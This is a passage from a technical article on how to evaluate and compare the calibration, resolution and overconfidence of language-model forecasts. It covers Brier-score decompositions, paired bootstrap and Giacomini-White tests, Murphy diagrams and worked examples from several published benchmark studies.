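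The same thing can happen when models assess their own answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their answers on 38 tasks, including finding a checkmate in one move and translating proverbs, and split the resulting Brier scores into calibration error and resolution. A model that gave all its chess answers low ratings and all its translations high ones could show resolution across the tasks even if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones within either task.

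Pooling can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives every question a probability of 0.6, and the event happens 80% of the time for one type of question and 40% of the time for another. If the two types are equally common, the overall rate is 60% and the pooled calibration error is zero. Within each type, the forecast is off by 0.2 and the calibration error is 0.04.

Hamill and Juras recommend calculating the skill score separately for each type, using that type's base rate, and then averaging the results. This requires enough questions of each type. A leaderboard with 100 questions in nine categories has about 11 in each, so noise in the components would be larger than most real differences. Another option is to choose questions with equal base rates, for example by asking whether a temperature will exceed the local median instead of a fixed threshold.

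### Claude Opus on Polymarket

Li and colleagues published the components for one of their models, a version of Claude Opus, with 95% bootstrap intervals. About half of their 3,000 questions resolved by the end of 2024, before the Claude models' assumed training cutoffs, and half resolved after June 2025:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 (0.016 to 0.034) | 0.012 (0.007 to 0.021) |
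| Resolution | 0.048 (0.040 to 0.061) | 0.034 (0.027 to 0.045) |
| Uncertainty component | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

The Opus version is unstated. The later score of 0.193 is closer to Opus 4.6's 0.192 than to Opus 4.1's 0.183. If the model is Opus 4.6, 51 of the roughly 1,500 later questions resolved before its training cutoff of August 2025.

On the later questions, a calibration error of 0.012 means that the stated probabilities were typically off by √0.012, or 11 percentage points. With ten bins, noise would account for only about 0.001 of this error, so the miscalibration is real. The resolution of 0.034 is 16% of the uncertainty component, and miscalibration cancels about a third of it. Perfect recalibration would lower the model's score from 0.193 to 0.181, an improvement larger than the gap between the best and worst Claude models in the study. Some of the resolution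 may come from recognizing question types, since the questions cover nine categories.

The model scored better on events after the cutoff, which it could not have read about, because those questions were easier. Its score improved from 0.207 to 0.193, while the uncertainty component fell by 0.018 because the later base rate was further from one half. The model's lead over the base rate, which is resolution minus calibration error, fell from 0.025 before the cutoff to 0.022 after it.

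Within that lead, the resolution fell by 0.014, as expected if the model had remembered some of the earlier outcomes, and the calibration error fell by 0.011. The two periods contain different questions, so the variance of each change is the sum of the variances for the two periods. Judging by the interval widths, each change is about two standard errors, which is borderline.

All four intervals extend further above the estimate than below it. This is typical of the bootstrap with these components, because noise in the original sample inflates them and resampling adds more noise, so most resampled values come out too high. *Calibration without Ground Truth* warns that for one measure of calibration, the bootstrap interval may not even contain the estimate.

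### Comparing components between models

A Diebold-Mariano test can't compare two models' calibration errors or resolutions, because it requires a score for each model on each question, and these components exist only for groups of questions. The groups also usually differ between the two models.

Comparing separate intervals, like those for Opus, would ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions. A run of surprising outcomes can reduce the resolution of both. The solution is a paired bootstrap:

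1. Draw N questions at random, with replacement, and keep both models' forecasts for each one.
2. Calculate the components for each model from scratch, including any binning or isotonic regression.
3. Subtract one model's component from the other's.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

If several questions depend on the same event, the evaluator should draw whole events instead.

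Pairing the forecasts by question can change whether a difference in resolution is significant. B's resolution is 0.0225 higher than A's. If we treat the forecasts as separate samples, the two resolutions have standard errors of about 0.015 and 0.013, so the difference has a standard error of 0.020 and isn't significant. But suppose A and B are on the same side of one half on 180 of the 200 questions, and B is right on 15 of the other 20. Then most of the sampling error is common to both and cancels in the difference, so the standard error falls to about 0.010 and the difference becomes significant.

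The upward bias in estimated calibration error partly cancels when one model's estimate is subtracted from the other's, but only if both models spread their forecasts over a similar number of groups. A model that uses the whole probability scale has more groups, and therefore more bias, than one that forecasts only 0.3 or 0.7, so it can appear worse calibrated when it isn't. Applying Ferro and Fricker's correction to both models reduces this problem.

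Li and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare Brier scores but not their components. On the later questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. Without components for both models, we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 had worse resolution or calibration.

Small samples make such comparisons difficult even with the right method. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tested five ways of organizing agents that all ran on Claude Opus 4.6, using 100 Polymarket questions. They predicted in advance how each arrangement would affect calibration error and resolution, and got the direction right in three of five predictions. However, no pairwise difference between arrangements remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Three correct directions out of five is weak evidence,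 because noise alone can produce a calibration error of 0.017 with 100 questions in ten bins.

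## When the ranking depends on the kind of question or the scoring rule

A model with a better average score than another can still be worse on the questions a particular user asks. It can also have a better Brier score but a worse log score. In both cases, the ranking depends on what we choose to measure, and we can check how much that choice matters.

### Predicting the score difference

A Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the average score difference is zero. The Giacomini-White test (2006) checks whether anything known in advance predicts the difference, such as the topic, the number of days until the question resolves, or which model did better on earlier questions.

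With one such variable, x, the test uses the regression

d = α₀ + α₁x + error

where d is A's penalty minus B's on a question. The null hypothesis is that both coefficients are zero, so that the two models have equal expected scores whatever the value of x. The steps are:

1. Fit the regression by least squares.
2. Divide the sum of the squared fitted values by the sum of the squared differences. This is R².
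3. Multiply R² by the number of questions, n.
4. Compare nR² with a chi-square distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients. The 5% threshold is 3.84 for one coefficient, 5.99 for two and 16.92 for nine.

With only α₀ in the regression, nR² is almost the square of the Diebold-Mariano ratio, and 3.84 is the square of 1.96. The nR² version of the test assumes that the spread of the differences doesn't depend on x. Giacomini and White also give a version without this assumption.

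Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions about elections and 100 about the weather. A's average penalty is 0.02 lower than B's on elections and 0.02 higher on the weather, and within each topic the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. The average difference across all 200 questions is zero, so a Diebold-Mariano test detects no difference between the models. A regression with one coefficient for each topic has an R² of 0.0004/0.0104, or 3.8%, so nR² is 7.7 and the p-value is 0.02.

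If the test rejects, the user can calculate the predicted difference for each new question from the fitted coefficients and choose the model with the lower predicted penalty. In the example, that means A for elections and B for the weather, which lowers the average penalty by 0.01 compared with using either model throughout. The true reduction is probably smaller, because the same questions were used to choose the model for each topic and to measure the reduction. If x is the number of days to resolution and the fitted line is −0.02 + 0.0004x, the user chooses A for questions that resolve within 50 days and B for the rest. The user can also require a minimum predicted gain, for instance to cover the cost of running a second model.

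The test can detect only patterns in the variables the evaluator includes. Adding many variables doesn't solve this, because irrelevant ones raise the threshold and hide a real pattern.

*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* shows that the full null hypothesis, that nothing known beforehand predicts the difference, can't be true when forecasters keep re-estimating their models on a moving window of recent data, as Giacomini and White assumed. For many common kinds of time series, the hypothesis is also false without re-estimation. Rejecting a hypothesis that was never plausible tells us little, so the size and direction of the predicted differences matter more than the p-value.

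### Six models on Polymarket

The September 2026 study by Li and colleagues compares versions, sizes and topics on the same questions. It reports five paired comparisons on questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Sonnet 4.6 may have known some of the outcomes, because its training data ran until January 2026 and about 480 of its 1,152 questions had resolved by then. The p-values here are reconstructed from the intervals:

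| Change of model | Change in Brier score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 | below 0.001 |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.017 | 0.03 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 0.004 | −0.004 to 0.011 | 0.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | −0.005 to 0.014 | 0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.1 | −0.003 | −0.011 to 0.004 | 0.4 |

The larger Qwen model was clearly better than the smaller one. Opus 4.6 was worse than the older Opus 4.1, and Li and colleagues call this difference significant, but it isn't significant after correcting for the five comparisons. Its p-value is the second smallest of the five, so it would have to be below 0.0125 under Holm's procedure, or 0.02 under the looser Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Someone who had planned only the Opus comparison could use the uncorrected p-value, but Li and colleagues present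 all five together.

The decline from Opus 4.1 to 4.6 is also concentrated in a few topics:

| Topic | Questions | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Share of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 30% |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 21% |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 18% |
| Finance | 14 | 0.101 | 0.218 | 11% |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 7% |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 5% |
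| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 5% |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 1% |
| Entertainment | 14 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 1% |

Geopolitics, politics and finance account for about 60% of the decline but only 7% of the questions. Without the 34 geopolitical questions, the gap would shrink from 0.009 to about 0.007.

These figures are enough for a rough Giacomini-White test with one coefficient per topic. The overall interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.158 for the score differences. If that standard deviation were the same in every topic, nR² would be about 35, about twice the threshold of 16.92. Geopolitics contributes 22 of the 35, and the other eight topics contribute 13, which is below the threshold of 15.5 for eight coefficients.

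The evidence that the gap depends on topic therefore comes almost entirely from 34 questions, and it may be weaker than it looks. Geopolitical questions often concern the same war or negotiation, but Li and colleagues resampled questions individually, which treats them as independent. If all the questions came in groups of five, and score differences within each group had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would triple and the total would fall from 35 to about 12. If instead only the geopolitical differences had twice the assumed standard deviation, the total would be about 18, barely above the threshold.

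Even if the pattern is real, there is no reason to switch between these two models, because Opus 4.1 had the lower score in all nine topics. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, the rule would choose Sonnet only for sports, where its score was 0.010 better, and this would lower the average penalty over all questions by 0.0016. Switching gains little because the Claude models make similar errors. On the later questions, their penalties had an average correlation of 0.75.

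For someone choosing a model, topic matters only if it changes the gap between two models, and it hardly does so outside topics with few questions. Li and colleagues conclude that topic matters far more than the choice of model. Among topics with at least 20 questions, each Claude model's scores on its best and worst topics were 0.07 to 0.10 apart, while switching Claude models changed the score by less than 0.01. But raw Brier scores also depend on each topic's base rate, so the spread across topics mainly shows that some questions are harder than others.

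The study can't be used to rank current forecasting systems. Newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, have since appeared, and the tested models saw only the question, with no search results or market price. Li and colleagues note that internet access might change the comparison between versions.

Smaller studies can make the ranking seem to depend even more on the topic. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) compared four models on six topics, with 25 questions each. GPT-5 had the best Brier score in three topics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two and DeepSeek-R1 in one. In five of the six topics, the leader was ahead by 0.02 or less. If the score differences varied as much as those between the Opus models, a gap on 25 questions would have a standard error of about 0.03. When Karkar and Chopra added news articles to the prompts, the leaders in geopolitics and sports changed.

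One of their topic effects probably comes from the prompt. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly, the most of any model, but had the worst Brier score, 0.40. The scoring treated its stated confidence as the probability of "yes". If GPT-4.1 had always meant it that way, each correct answer would add at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. GPT-4.1 must sometimes have reported confidence in its own answer instead, as GPT-5.2 apparently did in Nel's study. A confident, correct "no" is then scored as a confident, wrong "yes". This makes a model look worst on topics where most events don't happen, regardless of how much it knows about them.

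### A Brier tie with different log scores

Forecasters A and B from the previous section both have a Brier score of 0.21. A says 0.7 or 0.3 and is on the right side of one half 70% of the time, while B says 0.9 or 0.1 and is on the right side 75% of the time. Their log scores are different:

- A: 0.70 × 0.357 + 0.30 × 1.204 = 0.611
- B: 0.75 × 0.105 + 0.25 × 2.303 = 0.655

B is wrong less often, but each of its mistakes is penalized almost twice as heavily as one of A's. With 200 questions, this difference is well within noise. If A's and B's forecasts were on the same side of one half on 180 of them, as in the earlier example, the gap of 0.044 would have a standard error of 0.050, and reaching 80% power would take about 2,000 questions.

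The ranking also depended on the scoring rule when Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one model with different proper scores as the reward. On 965 new questions, the copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score. The log-trained copy had the better log score, 0.513 against 0.519, and the lower calibration error. These gaps are tiny, and the researchers found that differences this small changed with the random seed used in training.

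### One threshold at a time

Users of a forecast often act when the probability exceeds some threshold θ. Suppose gritting a road costs £10,000 and leaving an icy road untreated causes £100,000 of damage. Gritting is worthwhile when the probability of ice is above θ = 0.1, the ratio of the two amounts. Compared with perfect foresight, gritting a road that stays clear wastes £10,000, and failing to grit an icy one costs an extra £90,000. As fractions of the £100,000 damage, these losses are θ and 1 − θ.

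A score for this one decision can therefore charge the forecaster

- 2θ if the forecast is above θ and the event does not happen
- 2(1 − θ) if the forecast is below θ and the event happens
- nothing otherwise

Every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these elementary scores over all thresholds. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces this result to work by Schervish and others and extends it to other kinds of forecast. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. If the event happens after a forecast of p, the penalty is 2(1 − θ) at every threshold θ between p and 1, which adds up to (1 − p)². If it does not happen, the penalty is 2θ at every threshold between 0 and p, which adds up to p².

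The log score weights each threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a threshold of 0.1 has 2.8 times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.01 has 25 times as much.

A Murphy diagram, named after Allan Murphy, plots the average elementary score against the threshold, with one curve for each forecaster. The area under a curve is the Brier score, and its height at 0.5 is the share of wrong yes-or-no calls. These are points on the curves for A and B:

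| Threshold | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Equal |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Equal |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Equal |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Equal |

A's curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.30, stays flat between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, and falls back to 0. B's curve follows the same line up to a threshold of 0.1, jumps to 0.25, stays there until 0.9, then drops to 0.1 and falls to 0. B is better for thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75 and worse from 0.10 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.90. The area between the curves where B is better equals the total area where A is better, so they tie on the Brier score. A has the better log score because the log score gives more weight to the thresholds where A is better.

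Someone who acts at probabilities of 0.15 or higher is worse off with B, because B assigns 0.1 to events that happen 25% of the time and the user would fail to act on them. A user whose threshold is 0.5 loses nothing from B's exaggeration and benefits from its better discrimination. B would lead on Beta(8,8), one of the scores that Turtel and colleagues used for training, because that score concentrates its weight near 0.5.

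### Forecast dominance

One forecaster dominates another if its expected elementary score is at least as good at every threshold. Its expected score is then at least as good under every proper scoring rule. Neither A nor B dominates the other. But if a user recalibrated B's forecasts to 0.75 and 0.25, B's new curve would never rise above 0.25 and would lie on or below A's everywhere, so the recalibrated B would dominate A.

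With a finite set of questions, one can check for dominance in the observed scores by comparing the two forecasters' curves at each probability that either of them stated, and immediately below it. Dominance can be rare. Ehm and colleagues examined ten artificial forecasters, modelled on participants in a forecasting survey, who gave probabilities for 21 events, and only three of the 45 pairs had a dominant member. The method avoids choosing a score in advance but can leave two forecasters unranked (*Murphy Diagrams*, 2017).

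Observed dominance can also be due to chance. Over 186 quarters, recession forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters were better at every threshold than those from a statistical model based on interest rates. But the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds. Those bands apply to one threshold at a time, so they don't test the whole curve.

Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, propose a test that does. To test the hypothesis that B dominates A:

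1. Average B's elementary score minus A's at each threshold, and find the largest average.
2. Flip a coin for each question. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of that question's difference at every threshold.
3. Find the largest average again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. Reject the hypothesis if the actual value exceeds 95% of the random ones.

For the 200 questions, the largest average is 0.15, at a threshold just above 0.1. Random sign changes would produce a value that high only about once in a thousand repetitions, so the test rejects the claim that B dominates A. For the opposite claim, that A dominates B, the largest average is only 0.05, and random sign changes would produce a value at least that high in roughly a third of repetitions. The test therefore can't rule out that A dominates B, even though B is better at every threshold between 0.25 and 0.75. If the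 pattern stayed the same, the test would need about 700 questions to have even a 50% chance of rejecting that claim.

The test is weak here because it doesn't divide each average by its standard error. The differences vary most near thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, and that noise means a difference at any other threshold must be larger to be significant. Ehm and Krüger also rely on an inequality that they state as a conjecture, though the test performed well in their simulations.

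### Rare and costly events

The log score is a better guide than the Brier score for decisions that depend on a low probability threshold, because it gives low thresholds more weight. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. This error raises the expected Brier score by 0.00008, the same as saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%. It raises the expected log score by 0.014, which is 87 times as much as the 50.9% forecast does. If protection costs 0.5% of the damage it prevents, it is worth paying for when the event's probability is above 0.5%. Someone who believes the 1% forecast will therefore always pay for protection. Someone who believes the 0.1% forecast will never pay for it and will lose 1% of the damage on average, twice what protection costs.

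Rare events also have little influence on a mixed leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster that predicts the rare events perfectly but always forecasts 50% on the other questions has a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster that always forecasts 5% on the rare events but lowers its Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall and ranks higher. The log score reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. Always forecasting the base rate gives an average log loss of 0.20 on the rare events and 0.69 on the others, so a forecaster still has much less to gain on the rare events. Scoring the two types separately avoids the problem.

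A calibration measure alone can favour the less useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecast is worse calibrated, since 20% of the favourites won rather than 10%, but it is more informative. Its Brier score is 14% better than the uniform forecast's, and its log score is 43% better.

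The log score's sensitivity to small probabilities also has drawbacks. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that it treats giving an extremely improbable event zero probability as "an unforgivable sin" if the event then happens. Errors in recording outcomes make this worse. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI system with web search resolved questions automatically. If 2% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, an event with a true probability of 1% will appear to happen about 3% of the time, which makes 3% the best forecast under any proper score. The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster who honestly says 1%, but under the log score a few recording errors can outweigh real differences in skill. Paleka and colleagues show that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who knows them all can improve its expected log score by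 never going below 3.8% or above 96.2%.

Limiting extreme forecasts keeps the log score finite, but the lower limit has to be well below the probability at which people act. Turtel and colleagues' limit of 0.1% would suit a decision threshold of 1% but not one of 0.05%. Evaluators can also design a proper score around the relevant thresholds, though a score labeled "low-probability" can still give little weight to very low ones. Turtel and colleagues' Beta(2,8) score emphasizes low probabilities, but its weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, and at 1% it gives less weight than the Brier score does.

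Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. Readers can then see when a ranking depends on the measure, but the evaluator still needs to name the main score before seeing the results. Otherwise, whoever reports the comparison can pick a score that favours the model they prefer. No score makes up for having too few events. With a base rate of 1%, a thousand questions include only about ten events, and these mostly determine which model appears better at foreseeing them.

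## What the decompositions show about overconfidence

Calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident, because probabilities that are too high and probabilities that are too low both raise it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) estimate their chance of success while they worked. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 27% of the tasks. Their estimates averaged 37% halfway through the work, which was 10 points too high, and 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was 10 points too low. Yet the expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.21.

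### Three measures of overconfidence

Suppose three models each answer 200 questions. Each is 60% confident in 100 of its answers and 90% confident in the other 100:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at 60% confidence | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Right at 90% confidence | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Signed gap | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Slope | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Wrong at 90% confidence | 20% | 20% | 0% |

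The signed gap is the average confidence minus the share of right answers. All three models have an average confidence of 0.75. X is right 65% of the time, so its gap is +0.10 and it is overconfident. Z is right 85% of the time and is underconfident.

The slope comes from a recalibration regression, which uses stated confidence to predict whether an answer is correct. A slope of 1 means accuracy rises as fast as confidence. Y's confidence rises by 0.30 between its two groups of answers, but its accuracy rises by only 0.10, so its slope is one third. Y is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%, and the two errors cancel in the signed gap. Platt scaling fits a similar regression to log-odds. X's slope on that scale is 0.77, so published slopes are comparable only if they use the same scale.

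The error rate among the most confident answers is the simplest of the three measures. X and Y are wrong on 20 of the 100 answers they give with 90% confidence. A calibrated model would be wrong on about 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

For forecasts of events, confidence has to mean the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster rates as more likely. Otherwise forecaster B from the earlier sections, which forecast 0.9 and 0.1 equally often, would have a gap of zero. B gave the outcome it rated as more likely a probability of 0.9, but that outcome happened only 75% of the time, a signed gap of +0.15.

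### Confident errors and skipped checks

Confident errors are most dangerous when a system uses its confidence to decide whether to act. A coding agent might merge a change without human review once its confidence passes a threshold. A security monitor might withhold an alarm when it rates an activity as almost certainly harmless. In both cases, nobody checks the confident answers, so the mistakes among them go unnoticed.

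Suppose a review costs £75 and always finds a bug, while an undetected bug costs £500. Skipping the review then makes sense when the probability of a bug is below 15%, and the 90% answers of all three models appear to qualify. Skipping 100 of these reviews saves £7,500. With Z there are no bugs, so the full saving is kept. With X or Y there are 20 bugs, which cost £10,000 and turn the saving into a £2,500 loss. Mistakes in the 60% answers cause no such loss because those answers are still reviewed.

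An average over all answers can hide this problem. If 5% of a model's answers pass the threshold, an error of 20 percentage points among them adds just 0.01 to the ECE.

### KalshiBench

Nel's set of 300 Kalshi questions, published in December 2025 under the name KalshiBench, is a widely applicable design for testing overconfidence about the future. All the questions closed after the latest training cutoff among the five models, and no recurring series supplied more than two. The prompt told the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant. These are the main results, with signed gaps calculated from Nel's figures for confidence and accuracy:

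| Model | Right answers | ECE | "Yes" answers | Forecasts of 50% or more | Signed gap (points) | Wrong above 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 0.120 | 109 | 123 | +4.5 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 0.284 | 96 | 257 | +9.4 | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67% | 0.298 | 81 | 222 | +12.3 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 0.395 | 69 | 299 | +14.8 | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 66% | 0.297 | 72 | 180 | +16.0 | 32% |

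Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better published Brier score than a constant forecast of the base rate. But the table suggests that DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, like GPT-5.2, often reported confidence in their own answers instead of the probability of "yes". DeepSeek gave "yes" a probability of at least 50% on 257 questions but answered "yes" on only 96. The published ECEs and Brier scores of these four models are therefore poor measures of their calibration.

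The signed gap largely avoids the problem. Nel's average confidence counts a 20% forecast as 80% confidence in "no", so a model that is 80% sure of "no" gets the same value whether it writes 20 or 80. With 300 questions, the gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Four of the models were clearly overconfident, though by far less than their ECEs suggest. Claude's gap of 4.5 points could be due to chance.

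Nel's error rates above 70%, 80% and 90% confidence also allow a rough recalculation of GPT-5.2's Brier score. If every number the model gave was its confidence in its own answer, the score would be about 0.25 instead of the published 0.433. A score of 0.25 is only slightly worse than the base rate's 0.24. The model's answers were right about 72% of the time above 90% confidence and 56% of the time below 70%, so its confidence rose roughly twice as fast as its accuracy, which is a milder version of Y's fault.

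Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, based mainly on GPT-5.2 having the highest ECE. The three models Nel describes as using extended reasoning do have the largest signed gaps, but they come from different companies and differ in many other ways. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) is a better test because it varied the level of reasoning directly. Its agents predicted their own scores on research tasks and were overconfident on average, but the level of reasoning had almost no effect on the size of the error. Giving the agents more information reduced the error.

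### Current models on two knowledge tests

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The models state their confidence in each answer, and Scale Labs reports the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the calibration error in Murphy's formula. When the test launched, models typically got under 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points.

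These are four entries from late November 2026. The last column shows the calibration error of a model with the same accuracy that is always 100% sure, which is simply its share of wrong answers:

| Position | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| 37 | 8.1% | 82 | 92 |

Much of the fall in calibration error since the launch comes from higher accuracy. The error of a model that always claimed certainty would fall from 92 to 45 just from answering more questions correctly. The leading entry's error is 86% of what it would be if it always claimed certainty, and the figure for the weak model in 37th place is 89%. The leader is far more accurate but almost as overconfident, relative to how often it is wrong.

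The second and third entries are level on accuracy but have very different calibration errors, which are 0.04 and 0.26 when squared. Resolution can contribute at most 0.249 at 46.4% accuracy, which is less than the third model's 0.26. Its stated confidence must therefore be worse than giving every answer a constant 46%, apart from differences within bins. Noise can't explain the gap in calibration error, since it would account for an error of about 5 points even with bins of only 100 answers. Scale Labs still treats the two models as equals on its leaderboard because it ranks by accuracy.

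*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that tests whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and a refusal scores zero. The final score is the average multiplied by 100. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score when its chance of being right exceeds 50%.

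According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score implies that it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. Carbon gave a wrong answer on only 11% of the questions it didn't get right. Combined with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and fewer than 5% wrong.

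The lead depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost nine points, answering would be worthwhile only above 90% confidence. With the same answers, Carbon would score about 17 and Fable about −130. Fable might decline more questions under such a rule, but we can't tell from the published results whether it would decline the right ones.

A low rate of wrong answers is not enough for a good score either. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to just 4% of the questions it didn't get right, but it isn't among the top three, so its accuracy is at most about 48%.

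### Self-assessments beyond confidence

Researchers separately measure how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, usually with the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random confidence and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, X has an AUROC of 0.66 and Y has 0.57. Subtracting 10 points from every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order.

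The AUROC averages over the whole confidence scale, so it can miss problems among the most confident answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that the confidence of Llama-3-Base varied more among its wrong answers than among its right ones, while Mistral and Llama-3-Instruct showed the reverse. When confidence varies more among wrong answers, more of them can end up at the highest values, where they would pass a threshold.

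In their May 2026 study, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked 12 models to give seven ratings from 1 to 10 after each answer, including their confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it. In the Brier score decomposition, confidence had reasonable resolution but a high calibration error, and its signed gap was almost always positive. Effort, reverse-scored so that low effort predicts success, had the best resolution and the lowest calibration error. The confidence gap was smaller in larger models on easier tasks, but it stayed large on hard ones.

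Effort's advantage in calibration is hard to interpret. An effort rating of 3 out of 10 isn't a 70% chance of success, so the calibration error depends on how the researchers convert ratings to probabilities. The advantage in separating right from wrong answers doesn't depend on that conversion. The best single rating for each model, usually effort or ability, had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did.

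The study also tested whether models could use these assessments to decline questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 28% of the hard questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 32% of the questions it answered. This rose to 35% when the prompt told it to consider its confidence first, 39% when it considered effort, and 42% when it considered confidence, effort and ability together. Gemini 3.0 Flash stayed between 52% and 53% throughout because it rarely declined the questions it would have got wrong, even though its ratings beforehand predicted which ones those were.

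### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems that require changes to several files. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model inspected the proposed change, without running any tests, and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Signed gap (points) | AUROC |
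|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | +38 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | +55 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | +34 | 0.55 |

The standard error of each success rate is less than 5 points, so all three gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The AUROCs are barely above chance, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70. Estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better in all three models, but none of the differences were significant. In one case, an agent gave itself a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible solution, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

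Asking several models would not have helped much. On 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Other studies also find overconfident agents but differ on how informative the agents' estimates are. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged their own results as embodied agents, which carry out tasks in a physical or simulated environment. Their judgments became more accurate once a task was over, but their confidence rose too, and the ECE was between 0.09 and 0.35. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence was always too high but still useful for ranking attempts by how likely they were to succeed.

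### Do models differ more in confidence or in self-knowledge?

On the same tasks, models seem to differ more in how confident they are overall than in how well they recognize their mistakes. In the coding study, the signed gaps of Gemini and Claude are 21 points apart, more than three standard errors even if we ignore that they attempted the same tasks. The AUROCs of all three models are within 0.07 of each other, well within noise. The two entries on Humanity's Last Exam with equal accuracy and very different calibration errors also support this.

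One hundred tasks are too few to detect moderate differences in AUROC, and Scale Labs doesn't report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The AA-Omniscience results could mean either that Carbon is more cautious than Fable or that it is better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

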